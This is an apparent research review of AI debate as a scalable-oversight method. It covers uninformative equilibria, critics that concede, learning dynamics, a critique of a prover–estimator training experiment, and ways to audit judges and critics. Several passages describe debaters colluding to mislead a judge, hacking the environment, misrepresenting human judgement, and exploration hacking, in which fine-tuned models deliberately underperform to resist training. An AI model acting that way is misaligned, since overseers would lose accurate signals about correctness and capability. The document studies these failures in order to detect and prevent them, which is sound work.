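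The estimator in the last row states 0.9 for every claim and gets the same Brier score, 0.09, as the one in the second row, simply because most of the claims it judges are true. In prover–estimator debate, the prover chooses the subclaims. If it pads its arguments with obvious truths, the score can improve while the estimator learns nothing, so the score is hard to interpret without the share of true claims.

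When the estimator is stuck at 0.5, the prover also has less incentive to answer correctly. The random draw that decides the starting reward then matches correct and wrong answers equally often, so only the later rewards for correcting probabilities can favour correct answers.

The estimator may have little incentive to move away from 0.5. Suppose half of the subclaims are true and neither player can distinguish them from the false ones. An estimator that states 0.5 loses nothing on average. If it randomly assigns 0.9 to some and 0.1 to others, the prover can challenge the first group as overestimated and the second as underestimated, gaining 0.4 on average each time. The estimator benefits from moving away from 0.5 only if it can already separate true subclaims from false ones to some degree. At least one training run produced estimates near 0.5, but that alone does not establish an equilibrium,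 since an estimator that never learned anything could produce the same numbers.

### Two copies with the same answer

Some debates are uninformative because the debaters have nothing to disagree about. Wells's team saw this in protocols where two debaters each chose their own answer. The debaters often presented essentially the same solution, then agreed with each other, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial details. The team reports this observation without figures and gives it as one reason for switching to a solver and a critic, where disagreement is built in.

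Two attempts by the same model should agree more often as the model improves. If a model answers 1,776 in 60% of attempts and 1,786 in the rest, two independent attempts agree 52% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 90%, they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, the judge has little but style to go by, as in the pairwise comparisons that Kenton's team tried.

Assigning the debaters opposite answers would guarantee a disagreement, but it would also prevent their choice of answer from improving with training and often force one of them to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. Wells's team wanted to avoid both problems.

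Debate can also become uninformative when the players disagree but know no more than the judge does, because a critic without an information advantage can write at length and add nothing. Buhl and colleagues reviewed the experiments available in 2025 and noted that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage.

### Critics that concede

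A concession is informative if the critic makes it more often when the answer is correct. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the critic concedes on 60% of those and 20% of the wrong ones. After a concession, the judge should raise its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct from 50% to 75%. If the critic always concedes or never does, the judge learns nothing from its choice.

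Experiments have come close to both extremes. In Wells's four-turn debates, the critic came to routinely agree with a solution before attacking it. Kenton and colleagues report that their critic rarely conceded by the end of training. Neither team reported a critic that settled into conceding every time without a later attack. Such a critic would be unlikely to last if its rewards were opposed to the solver's, since any objection that won a vote would earn it more reward. It could last if the judge ignored all its objections, or if it had some reason to let the solver win.

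### Collusion

Players collude if they help each other mislead the judge, for example when a critic sees an error and keeps quiet. Kenton and colleagues warn in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They argue that models that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude, but they did not report collusion in their own runs.

The zero-sum reward is the main protection against collusion. If the critic would receive 0.9 for naming an error and 0.3 for staying silent, each silence lowers its reward by 0.6. The solver gains that 0.6 but cannot share it with the critic within the game. Whenever the critic does name an error, the training update makes it more likely to do so again. Kenton and colleagues rely on this when they argue for starting with models that do not collude and training them in a way that discourages collusion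 at every step.

Zero-sum rewards no longer protect against collusion if the debaters can change them. Irving and colleagues considered a model strong enough to hack the debate environment, so that the game stopped being zero-sum and both debaters could "win forever". They hoped the opponent would win by reporting the attempt, but an opponent that shared in the benefit would have no need to report it. Buhl and colleagues add that a model standing in for human judges might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

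### Strategies the model never tries

A colluding critic could keep colluding even with sound rewards if it never tried the honest objection, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model produces. Wells's team ran 512 debates per training step. If a useful kind of critique appears once in a thousand attempts, it has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in a single step. If it appears once in a million attempts, the chance is only 5% over 100 steps. The rewards look the same whether the model is avoiding the critique on purpose or has never found it.

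Deliberate avoidance, or exploration hacking, is possible in principle for current models. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while keeping their performance on related tasks. The team also found that frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from the environment. The researchers had trained the resistance into the fine-tuned models, and the tasks were not debates, so the work does not show that debaters would do this unprompted.

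Buhl and colleagues call their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch". They also list the possibility that gradient descent gets stuck in a local optimum, and say they have no good evidence against it. Babbling would be an example, since training would have converged, further updates would bring no reward, and neither player would be hiding anything.

Several checks have been proposed for whether a trained model is playing well. One is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and see how much reward it can reach, which gives a lower bound on what the trained model should have found. Another is to freeze the solver and keep training the critic against it. If the solver's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the solver was already playing well. This check depends on the critic actually searching for flaws in the solver's answers, so it could miss a weakness that both players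 avoid or that neither can find.

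## What happened when prover–estimator debate was trained

The theorems about prover–estimator debate show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Guan and Hou, of Harvard University, tried to train language models with the protocol and published their results in the AAAI Symposium Series in June 2026. They describe their work as the first end-to-end implementation. Training produced neither a well-calibrated estimator nor a prover that adapted to it, and they conclude that sound incentives do not guarantee that gradient-based training will find the intended equilibrium. Their experiment is poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true.

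### The training loop

The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate concerned the claim that a particular option was the right answer. As in the original protocol, the prover split the claim round by round until it was simple enough for an oracle to decide. Guan and Hou assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions, so they used two language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of human judgement. They checked each final claim several times and took the majority verdict.

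In the main run, the prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters, but had separate weights from then on. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

In each iteration, the system ran three debates on every claim in a batch. It then updated the estimator by supervised learning to lower its Brier score on subclaims the oracle had labelled true or false. It updated the prover by reinforcement learning, but only in every fifth iteration. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

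The prover trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the method Wells's team used, GRPO compares each debate's reward with the average for a group of debates that start from the same point (here, presumably, the three debates on each claim). Most versions also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the prover drifts from the starting model.

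### Where the game departed from the protocol

Guan and Hou say they carefully aligned the rewards with the theory, but their description of the game does not support this. The game keeps the two roles and the idea that the prover leads, but leaves out most of the betting that makes up the original game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

| | Original protocol | Guan and Hou's version |
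|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | The prover chooses it | It comes, for example, from a base model or a random draw among the options |
| Bets | The prover declares each probability too low, too high or about right | They describe no such declaration |
| Link between a claim and its subclaims | A fixed rule computes one from the other | The prover writes free text, with no rule |
| Prover's reward | A formula with weights that grow each round | A description in words |
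| Estimator's reward | It loses whatever the prover gains | The Brier score on labelled subclaims |

The change to the estimator's reward is defensible, because the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities directly and doesn't depend on a skilled prover. But the players' rewards no longer sum to zero, so the theorems about the zero-sum game don't cover the modified game. The Brier score also requires a truth label for every subclaim it scores, and the protocol was designed to work without such labels.

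Guan and Hou do not make clear how they obtained the labels. They write that the oracle's verdict on the last claim "induces correctness labels for the path of subclaims" above it, which cannot work in general. Suppose a prover defends 37 × 48 = 1,786 with the true subclaim 37 × 50 = 1,850 and the false subclaim 37 × 2 = 64. If the debate continues with 37 × 50, the oracle confirms that subclaim. Labelling every claim above it as true would mark 1,786 as correct and penalise an estimator that had rightly doubted that answer. The original protocol never infers that a claim is true from one of its subclaims.

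Leaving out the declaration of "too low" or "too high" could also distort the prover's reward. Guan and Hou say only that they reward the prover for raising subclaims on which the estimator is miscalibrated and for reaching correct final answers. If they measured miscalibration as the distance between the estimator's probability and the truth, the prover would earn a reward for any claim that leaves the estimator unsure, because a probability of 0.5 is 0.5 away from the truth whether the claim is true or false. The original game avoids this by making the prover bet on the direction of the error.

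Finally, the original protocol is meant to train the prover to give correct answers. When the answer comes from another source, the prover can at best learn to argue about it.

### What the training curves showed

Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model. The estimator's Brier score, averaged over each set of three debates, varied widely. A few averages were zero, the score for perfect predictions, but only because the estimator had failed to state a valid probability and the missing score counted as no error.

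With training on, the Brier score lacked some of the highest spikes early in the run but never improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few positive spikes that didn't last, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost perfectly flat. The larger models did no better, as their Brier scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

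Noise could have hidden a modest improvement in the estimator. Suppose 60% of subclaims are true. An estimator that assigns every subclaim a probability of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.28, and one that assigns 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. If each point on the curve averages three independent subclaims, the points for the overconfident estimator have a standard deviation of 0.17, about four times the 0.04 difference between the expected scores. Averaging about 70 such points would reduce the standard error to 0.02.

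The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Guan and Hou do not report how many subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator that labeled every subclaim true would also score 0.6.

The paper includes one transcript, from the 3-billion-parameter model after training. The prover's first subclaim does not represent the main claim, and the next subclaim is not directly connected to the first. The estimator gives a probability near 0.5 at every level, although its prompt contains the whole passage.

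### Exploitation, uninformative play or no learning

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria, but their results don't show either outcome.

The prover's reward stayed negative or near zero during training, whereas it would have risen if the prover had learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou write in their discussion that the reward gave the prover no way to learn to exploit the estimator's errors, which contradicts their abstract.

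The main evidence for an uninformative equilibrium is the estimates near 0.5 in a single transcript. An estimator that always states 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the claims are true, so its curve would be flat. The score in the same model's run fluctuated heavily. Unless invalid outputs caused the swings, the estimator cannot have consistently given estimates near 0.5 throughout that run.

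No one tested whether the players were in equilibrium either. In the original game, a prover can avoid losses by declaring every probability about right, which lets it keep any starting reward. So a prover that keeps losing reward on average in that game isn't playing a best response, and the players aren't in equilibrium. This reasoning may not apply to Guan and Hou's version, because without a formula for the prover's reward, we can't tell what a negative value means.

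The flat KL divergence suggests that the prover failed to learn. Guan and Hou say that the trained prover behaved much like a fixed model that sometimes won by chance, and that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results. They conclude that learning failed to produce an adaptive prover. A prover that has barely changed hasn't converged to any strategy, so whatever was uninformative about its play was probably there from the start.

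Reinforcement learning can move models of this size away from their starting point. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, a 2026 paper on logical reasoning, shows the KL divergence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rising gradually during training. The tasks and rewards were different, so the comparison shows only that a flat KL curve is not inevitable.

Several features of Guan and Hou's setup could have kept the prover from changing. One is the small number of updates, although it may not be decisive. *PROVE* (2026), which trains language models not to collude, uses only 12 updates, but it has a much larger model, 16 interactions of six episodes each per update, and no KL penalty. A strong KL penalty would be enough on its own to keep the prover from changing, and Guan and Hou do not report the strength of theirs.

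Small groups could be another cause. Suppose each debate is either a win or a loss for the prover, and it wins 10% of them by chance. Then in 73% of groups of three, every debate has the same result, and these groups give GRPO no training signal. With groups of eight, which Wells's team used, the share is 43%.

The paper omits other results that it announces. The abstract mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations using PCA and t-SNE, two methods for displaying high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, but the results do not include one. Guan and Hou also announce comparisons with a trained model that answers directly and with an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but they report only a comparison with the untrained players. They say they computed accuracy on held-out questions separately but give no figure, so readers cannot tell whether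 training made the answers better, worse or no different.

### A structural failure or weak models

Guan and Hou match each assumption of the theory with a failure, and argue from this that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". Yet they list model size and limited computing power first among the likely reasons for the lack of learning, and they read the estimator's uncertainty in the transcript as a sign that the task needs more advanced models. The similar results at three sizes don't rule out scale as a cause, because all three models may be too weak to break down a claim about a long passage.

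Guan and Hou name other limitations. The debates were shallow, and training did not directly reward coherent subclaims. They also did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment provides no evidence about the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They add that their results do not refute prover–estimator debate.

An experiment can show a mismatch between incentives and optimisation only if its rewards favour good play and the learner still fails to find it. Guan and Hou list "noisy rewards weakly correlated with correctness" among the problems, so it is doubtful that the rewards favoured good play here. If the rewards barely depended on the truth, better optimisation would not have produced a truthful prover.

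The estimator's failure had little to do with the game. It was trained with supervised learning, and since the prover hardly changed, the kind of subclaims the estimator saw should have hardly changed either. A model that can't learn calibrated probabilities under those conditions has an ordinary learning problem, perhaps caused by bad labels, too little data or too little capacity.

The theory also does not predict a signal too weak to detect in debates this shallow. The transcript has two levels of subclaims. If the original rewards applied, with two rounds of splitting and a stability parameter ρ of 2, an honest prover's guaranteed reward would be 1/2³, or 0.125. If rewards varied between debates with a standard deviation of 0.5, 64 debates would be enough to put that average two standard errors above zero.

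A more convincing test would start with an estimator already calibrated on such subclaims and a prover that already writes coherent ones. If training then moved the prover away from honest play, or failed to improve it despite reliable rewards, the game or the optimiser would be the more likely cause. Guan and Hou propose a staged plan along these lines for future work.

### Why learners can circle a good equilibrium

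Game theory supports the general claim better than the experiment does. Even when rewards are exact and each player has only two options, learning can fail to converge to an equilibrium.

Suppose a solver has a wrong answer and can hide the error in either the algebra or the arithmetic of its solution. The critic has room to check only one. It wins 1 from the solver if it checks the part with the error, and loses 1 to the solver otherwise. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, after a version in which two players each show a coin.

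Let *p* be the probability that the critic checks the algebra and *q* the probability that the solver hides the error there. The critic's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), and the solver's is its negative. At the only equilibrium, both probabilities are 0.5, because if either player favoured one part, the other player could exploit this.

Now let both players adjust their probabilities at the same time by gradient steps of size η. Write *u* for *p* − 0.5 and *v* for *q* − 0.5. The steps are

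*u* → *u* + 4η*v* and *v* → *v* − 4η*u*,

and after each step

new (*u*² + *v*²) = (1 + 16η²) × old (*u*² + *v*²).

The distance from equilibrium grows with every step, however small η is. Suppose the critic starts at 0.6, the solver at 0.5, and η is 0.05. The critic checks the algebra slightly too often, so the solver moves its errors to the arithmetic. The critic follows, and the solver moves back to the algebra. One full cycle takes about 32 steps, and the distance grows by about 2% per step. At the 86th step, the solver's probability would pass 1, so it would always hide the error in the algebra.

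Over those 86 steps, however, the critic's average probability is 0.47 and the solver's is 0.48, both close to equilibrium. This follows from the update rule, under which the solver's total movement over *T* steps is −4η times the sum of the critic's deviations from 0.5. The critic's average deviation is therefore the solver's total movement divided by −4η*T*, which shrinks towards zero as long as the total movement grows more slowly than *T*.

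How play behaves after it reaches the edge depends on the algorithm. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) analysed a version in which the players add up all their past payoffs and derive their probabilities from the totals. In two-option games like this one, from some point on, at least one player is always using a single option with certainty. The long-run averages still converge to the exact equilibrium, even though the step size never shrinks.

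If the steps become infinitely small, the spiral becomes a closed circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved this kind of result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* for a large family of learning rules and for zero-sum games with any finite number of options. When the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. Play approaches equilibrium only when averaged over time.

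Other work suggests that realistic updates make matters worse. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) studies multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. In almost all zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead each player to eventually concentrate on one option. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when the updates are random, play concentrates around pairs of fixed choices, whereas the equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose at random.

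This matters for debate because developers normally use the model they have at the end of training, and its habits could come from any point on the circle. For example, a critic that checks only arithmetic at the end of training will miss every error in the algebra. Averaging the weights of earlier versions would not generally average their behaviour. A developer could instead save many versions and pick one at random for each debate, which would reproduce average play but require storing and running them all.

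Debate may not always require players to randomise. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also proved that if a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, and neither player randomises in it, the learning rules they studied converge to it. Giving the correct answer and supporting it honestly could be a non-random strategy of this kind. Deciding where to look for a hidden error is more like matching pennies, at least when the critic cannot check everything.

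Cycling does not explain what happened to Guan and Hou's prover, because a player that cycles keeps changing its behaviour. In the hiding game, a player that starts at 0.5 and reaches 0 or 1 has a KL divergence of 0.69 from its starting policy. A cycling prover would have had a KL curve that rises and falls, but theirs was flat.

### Letting one player learn faster

The equilibrium result in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies to training with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria", with the prover as leader. It does not assume that simultaneous updates work. Guan and Hou followed the paper's advice to let the estimator adapt faster, using five estimator updates for each prover update.

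The hiding game shows why a fast follower can help. Suppose the solver leads and the critic adapts fully before each of the solver's steps. If the solver hides its error in the algebra 60% of the time, the critic always checks the algebra. With η = 0.01, the solver then lowers that probability by 0.02 per step and reaches 0.5 after five steps. It then stays within 0.02 of 0.5, because the critic's response to any larger imbalance pushes it back. The critic keeps switching between the two parts, but this may not matter to a developer who wants to use only the solver.

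A critic that learns only somewhat faster than the solver gives a weaker result. If the follower (here the critic) has an effective learning rate *m* times that of the leader (the solver), the leader's swings around equilibrium are about 1/√*m* as wide as the follower's. With *m* = 5 and probabilities limited to between 0 and 1, the solver's probability could still range from about 0.28 to 0.72. With *m* = 25, it would stay between about 0.4 and 0.6. These numbers come from one toy game, but they suggest that giving the follower five updates for each of the leader's may not be enough for it to find its best response.

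*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses the limiting case, in which the leader's step size shrinks to zero relative to the follower's. The leader is then almost fixed while the follower adapts, and each leader step is taken against a follower that has already adapted. Play can settle at points where the leader is at a local optimum, taking the follower's response into account. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes a more direct but slower method, in which the follower finishes adapting before each leader step. In deep reinforcement learning, researchers often take a shortcut. The method in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the follower once, then updates the leader against the follower's current state.

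The shortcut can mislead the leader if the follower is still far from its best response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which applies a leader–follower game to training language models on preferences, shows in a simplified case that the follower's remaining error feeds directly into the losses the leader learns from. If an estimator still makes large errors, as Guan and Hou's did, the prover learns about those errors instead of the game the theorems describe, and frequent updates help only if they improve the estimator.

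*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* also proves that the players' latest strategies, not only their averages, converge in the same simplified case. The proof requires a finite number of situations and responses, each with its own adjustable probability, and a regularisation term in both players' objectives.

Regularisation can also have this effect in the hiding game. If each step also pulls both probabilities towards 0.5, by 0.5η times their distance from it, then with η = 0.05 the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step instead of growing by 2%. The KL penalty in GRPO pulls in a similar way, but towards the starting model. If the starting model is far from good play, a penalty strong enough to stop the cycling also stops the model from reaching good play.

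Adjusting the players' relative learning rates does not always work. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) gives a small game with constraints on the players' choices in which gradient steps settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, whatever the learning rates. The methods with guarantees thus cover only smooth games near a local solution, or games small enough to write out as a table. Debate between language models fits neither case, so experiments are needed to find out whether its good equilibria can be learned.

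### Regret minimisation with too many possible arguments

Another approach is to let play keep changing and aim only for good average play. A player's regret is the total reward it would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average play approaches equilibrium.

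Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied how to achieve this when the strategies are sentences. A standard algorithm keeps a probability for every possible message, which is infeasible in debate because there are 2³⁰⁰ possible messages if each is 300 bits long. They therefore assumed a subroutine that searches this space and returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

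Exact best replies can fail because they are predictable. In the hiding game, a critic that always checks the part where the solver has hidden more errors so far can lose every round to a solver that sees the pattern. An earlier lower bound, cited by Chen and colleagues, shows that algorithms using exact best replies can have regret that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, *N*. Here *N* is 2³⁰⁰, so the square root is 2¹⁵⁰. Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best reply solves this. The average regret per round over *T* rounds is then at most on the order of √(ln *N* / *T*), which falls to 0.1 after about 21,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues also devised an algorithm that controls a second kind of regret, but zero-sum debate does not need it.

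They then tested whether noise helps in actual debates. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 of the easier QuALITY questions for up to five rounds each, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. A third copy judged without seeing the passage. After each round, the debaters saw the probability it assigned to each answer. In the control condition, all three models always wrote their most probable next word. Chen and colleagues compared this with adding noise to the probabilities the debaters saw, making the debaters sample their words at random, and doing both.

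All three versions increased the share of correct verdicts, and the version with both changes increased it most. Only that increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). The evidence is weak, because a standard correction for comparing three versions against one control would require a *p*-value below 0.017.

The experiment also doesn't settle the question about training, because Chen and colleagues did not update any weights. A prompted GPT-3.5 is not guaranteed to find the best reply to its opponent's past arguments. To get the theoretical guarantee, a developer would need something close to a guaranteed best reply in every round, and achieving that may be as hard as the learning problem it is supposed to solve.

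## How to tell the failures apart

Guan and Hou reported that their agents exploited the estimator or fell into uninformative play, but their measurements suggested that the prover had hardly learned. This mistake is easy to make from reward and accuracy curves because different failures can produce the same curve. Reward stays flat if the players have stopped learning, if they never started, or if both are improving at the same rate. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check the records, measure the judge's errors, compare saved versions of the players, and test whether their messages affect the verdict.

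### Checking the records

The easiest test is to look for faults in the scoring software. In Guan and Hou's records, a missing probability counted as zero error. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, but if a fifth of its outputs contain no valid probability and each counts as zero, its average drops to 0.20, which looks like learning. If the same code also sets the training loss, it rewards the estimator for not giving a valid probability. The remedy is to count invalid outputs separately and plot their share next to the score.

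Penalties for invalid outputs can mislead in the other direction. Kenton and colleagues replaced a player's whole reward with −1 if its private reasoning was in the wrong format. A solver that would otherwise average 0.7 falls to 0.615 if 5% of its outputs break the format, even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

The judge's outputs need the same check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, describes a test of shorter instructions for a judge, gpt-oss-20B. With the shorter instructions, the share of debate verdicts that the team's program could read fell from over 99% to 87%, and the judge's measured performance fell too. The team suspects that unreadable verdicts caused at least part of the drop in performance.

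The reference answers can also be wrong. Elasky's team used an automated pipeline to review all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests, and found a quality problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test expected nine days. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the test failed them. In earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, the judge accepted 90% of answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it read the answer alone. The team traced these results to faulty tasks and tests, although they look like severe judge hacking.

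### Measuring the judge's two kinds of error

With reliable reference answers, a researcher can sort the judge's verdicts into the four cells of a confusion matrix: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted, and wrong answers rejected. Any single number computed from these cells leaves out some of the information in them.

Raw accuracy hides a judge that never says no. If 608 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8%. Macro-F1 exposes this judge. For the correct answers, F1 is twice the number accepted, divided by that same number plus both kinds of error:

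2 × 608 / (2 × 608 + 392 + 0) = 0.756.

For the wrong answers, the judge rejects none, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.378.

Macro-F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how often the judge accepts answers, even when its verdicts are random. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of answers at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton's team used to detect hacking, is 0 for both.

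Splitting the errors shows more than any of these scores. In one of the pairings that Elasky's team tested, Claude Opus 4.6 solved visual puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. The published error shares, combined with the 72 correct answers out of 119, give these rates:

| What the judge read | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 63% | 35% | 40% | 0.24 |
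| The answer and the solver's defence | 70% | 4% | 70% | 0.36 |
| A full debate | 81% | 1% | 47% | 0.61 |

When the solver defended its answer without an opponent, the judge's accuracy rose by 7 points and its MCC rose from 0.24 to 0.36, but the judge also accepted far more wrong answers. A solver in training learns about correctness from the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and that gap rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. In the full debate, it was 0.52. Only 47 answers were wrong, so the last digit of these rates is unreliable, but the pattern is large enough to hold despite that.

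The MCC can also be the same for opposite failures. Suppose again that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge fooled by a solver might accept 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. A judge intimidated by a critic might accept only 13 of the correct answers and 1 of the wrong ones. Both judges have an MCC of 0.20.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC. That works in their runs but could raise a false alarm elsewhere. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *s* and *f* the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *a* the share it accepts overall. Then

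MCC = (*s* − *f*) × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))).

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61 when the solver is right 70% of the time. If the solver improves to 95% and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, the MCC drops to 0.39. The solver's accuracy varied less in the runs by Kenton's team, so this effect is small there.

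With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, Kenton's team saw the MCC start lower than with the ordinary judge but decline at a similar rate. Accuracy held up almost as well, so the team suggests that the MCC's rate of decline is a better predictor of whether accuracy will hold than its level, although a low level slows training.

### Auditing the critic and the judge before training

Taking the same measurements on untrained models can show whether a critic is likely to help. Elasky's team proposes two checks that use a small set of questions with known answers.

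The first is whether the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's in one and only 0.7 points above it in the other. A more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, was positive in all five pairings, so it didn't predict where debate would help.

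The second test is whether the judge checks the critic's claims or just accepts them. The team had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the verdict was right and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

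In one gpt-oss transcript, the judge accepted a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.99, despite a correct objection. The solver's program printed 4 when its input *n* was 0, but the right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input, though it misreported what the program would print. Before accepting the answer, the judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program did not have.

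There were only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the results cannot show which one matters. Weak models may simply fail at both. A further experiment supports the first condition more directly. The team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one on the same set of finished debates. The larger judge scored 0.80 on the answers alone, up from 0.66, and the gain from reading the critic's opening fell from 0.185 to 0.046. The critic's arguments were the same, so the gain shrank because the larger judge already scored higher without them.

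The measure of checking is weaker evidence, partly because no person reviewed the model's coding of the transcripts. Where debate helped, the judges' scores also ended up within 3 points of the critics', as one would expect if the judges simply copied the critics. A good way to separate copying from checking is to look only at questions where the critic was wrong, because a judge that checks should overrule the critic on some of them.

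Researchers also need to repeat the audit once training starts. The critics in this work could agree with the solver, and they were instructed that they would lose if they opposed a correct answer. In the training runs of Kenton's and Wells's teams, however, the critic earned reward only from rejections. A critic that opposes every answer has a macro-F1 of 0.23 when 70% of answers are correct, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can't measure such a critic's ability from its stated positions, so they have to prompt it separately to judge which answers are correct.

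### Forecasting training by selecting samples

An audit measures the models as they are, whereas Arcadia Alignment designed its selection experiment to forecast what pressure to win would do to them, without a training run. After the judge had scored every pairing of a solution with a critique, the team calculated each solution's average score against a critic that keeps the most damaging of *m* critiques. It then calculated which solution a solver would submit if it kept the best-scoring of *n* solutions.

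No new sampling is needed for different values of *n*. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), and the solver draws *n* of them with replacement, it submits the one with rank *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected. The solver's accuracy at that level of selection is the sum of these chances over the correct solutions.

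On the programming questions, stronger selection against the judge alone raised the judge's score but lowered the solver's accuracy, as in the solver-only training runs of Kenton's team. On visual puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the over-optimisation on programming and formal proofs. Using the most damaging critiques brought no further gain, but the team calls this result inconclusive because stricter selection from a fixed pool relies on fewer critiques and makes the estimates noisier.

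A better critic can make no difference to which solution is selected. Suppose that before any critique, the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, so selection picks the wrong one. Each solution then has two equally likely critiques. The correct solution scores 0.7 under both of its critiques, while the wrong one scores 0.9 under a vague critique and 0.1 under a critique that names the error. The wrong solution averages 0.5 against a typical critic and 0.3 against a critic that keeps the better of two draws. Both averages are below 0.7, so selection picks the correct solution with either critic.

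A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment, separates two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had almost no effect except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

The transcripts show where selection did help. On half of the ten programming questions, stronger critics won by finding an input on which the solution failed. One solver had to calculate the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every point of a tree, starting at the centre. It proposed a formula that gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique worked through this case, also got 6, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique put the right value at 4, and the score fell to 0. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right value is 5, because the walk takes one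 step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the second. The verdict was right, since the formula does fail on this input, but the judge evidently missed the critic's arithmetic error.

The forecast is cheap compared with a large training run. With rebuttals, it took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500 per question.

### Frozen or trained critics

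Arcadia's results suggest that an untrained critic may be enough, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that frozen critics were no better than having no critic. Differences between the two set-ups could explain the conflicting results.

Best-of-20 sampling and training differ most in how far they move the solver from the original model. Keeping the best of 20 samples gives a KL divergence from that model of at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05. Training can move the solver much further and can spread one trick across all questions. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed source of reward, so a solver that trains against them for long enough would probably learn their shared blind spots.

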